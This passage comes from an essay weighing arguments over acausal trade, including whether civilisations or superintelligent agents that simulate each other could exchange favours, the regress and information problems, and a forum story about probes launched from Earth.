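A defender answered that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each one is simulated by a million others on average, however many civilisations there are. Each civilisation could do favours only for those that its simulations show doing favours for the civilisations they simulate. A free-rider would lose the favours of every civilisation that had simulated it accurately.

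This is a good answer if the simulated civilisations exist. The total number of civilisations then cancels out, and with *p* at 0.8, a favour has to be worth only 1.7 times what the giver gives up. But if nine out of ten simulated civilisations are wrong guesses that exist nowhere, each civilisation does ten favours for every one that reaches a real recipient, and the required ratio is 17 again. Sampling removes the dependence on the total number, but the required ratio now depends on the share of correct guesses in the same way as it did on *q*.

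The plan also brings back the regress. A simulated civilisation has to simulate a million others before it acts, and each of those has to do the same. With grounded simulation, each run could simulate the others only about one time in a million, or the number of runs would explode. Each civilisation would then almost always do favours without checking the others. Examining one partner at a time, as in the three-player version of grounded simulation, avoids the explosion but gives each civilisation much less information.

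The defender also suggested that a civilisation could insert its own world into the simulations that its simulated partner runs, so that each side would examine the other. This ensures that the simulated partner responds to the right civilisation, but it doesn't make the real partner examine that civilisation.

The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone would want to trade this way. The critic said that no decision theory is well enough established to support confident claims about acausal trade, and that the field overlooked updateless reasoning for its first half-century. The defender replied that only some powerful agents need to use a suitable theory. Even a causal decision theorist might trade if it thought it could be inside a partner's simulation, because its choice there would cause the real partner to act.

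### Missing computation and missing information

More computing power or a better method can overcome some of these obstacles. If a partner is too large to simulate, a proof or a shared contract can replace a full simulation. A participant in the discussion about contracts also suggested that an agent too large to simulate now may once have been small. Another agent could examine that early version, see what it had committed to, and rely on the commitment later.

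Other obstacles remain however fast the computer is. Simulating an agent requires its source code, which nobody has for an agent they have never observed. An unlimited computer could run every possible program, including the partner's, but the results wouldn't show which programs describe agents that exist. A commenter under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises the same objection to stories in which two superintelligent agents model each other in detail. The commenter says they could do so if each had a good description of the other, but neither has one.

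Computation can fill part of this gap. An agent that knows the laws of physics could simulate the formation of planets, the evolution of life and the growth of civilisations, and learn which kinds of agents are common. That would improve its estimates of *q* and *s*, and might show which favours are popular. These population statistics would be enough for Forethought's calculation or a widely shared norm, but a bargain with one particular partner needs much more. The post also expresses hope for new evidence, and gives the example of craters on Mars, which looked random until people learned to read them as signs of water. Nobody has yet identified comparable evidence about agents that no signal can reach.

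Acausal trade has better prospects if the agents share a history. A forum commenter imagines that factions on Earth can't agree on how to use distant space, so they divide it and send out probes, each carrying agents built to pursue one faction's values. Space expands until the probes can no longer reach each other. By then, some have learned about regions that other probes control from light that left those regions earlier, and two groups realise that each would prefer the other's region. Each simulates the other and does what the other wants if the simulation shows that the other will reciprocate.

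These agents know that their partners were launched, what they value and perhaps their programs' original code, so the remaining problem is mostly computational. They could use grounded simulation, proofs or a contract written before departure, though a program's code may have changed since launch. The commenter admits that the story is convoluted and set up to favour trade, and thinks that trade between separate universes may well be unworkable.
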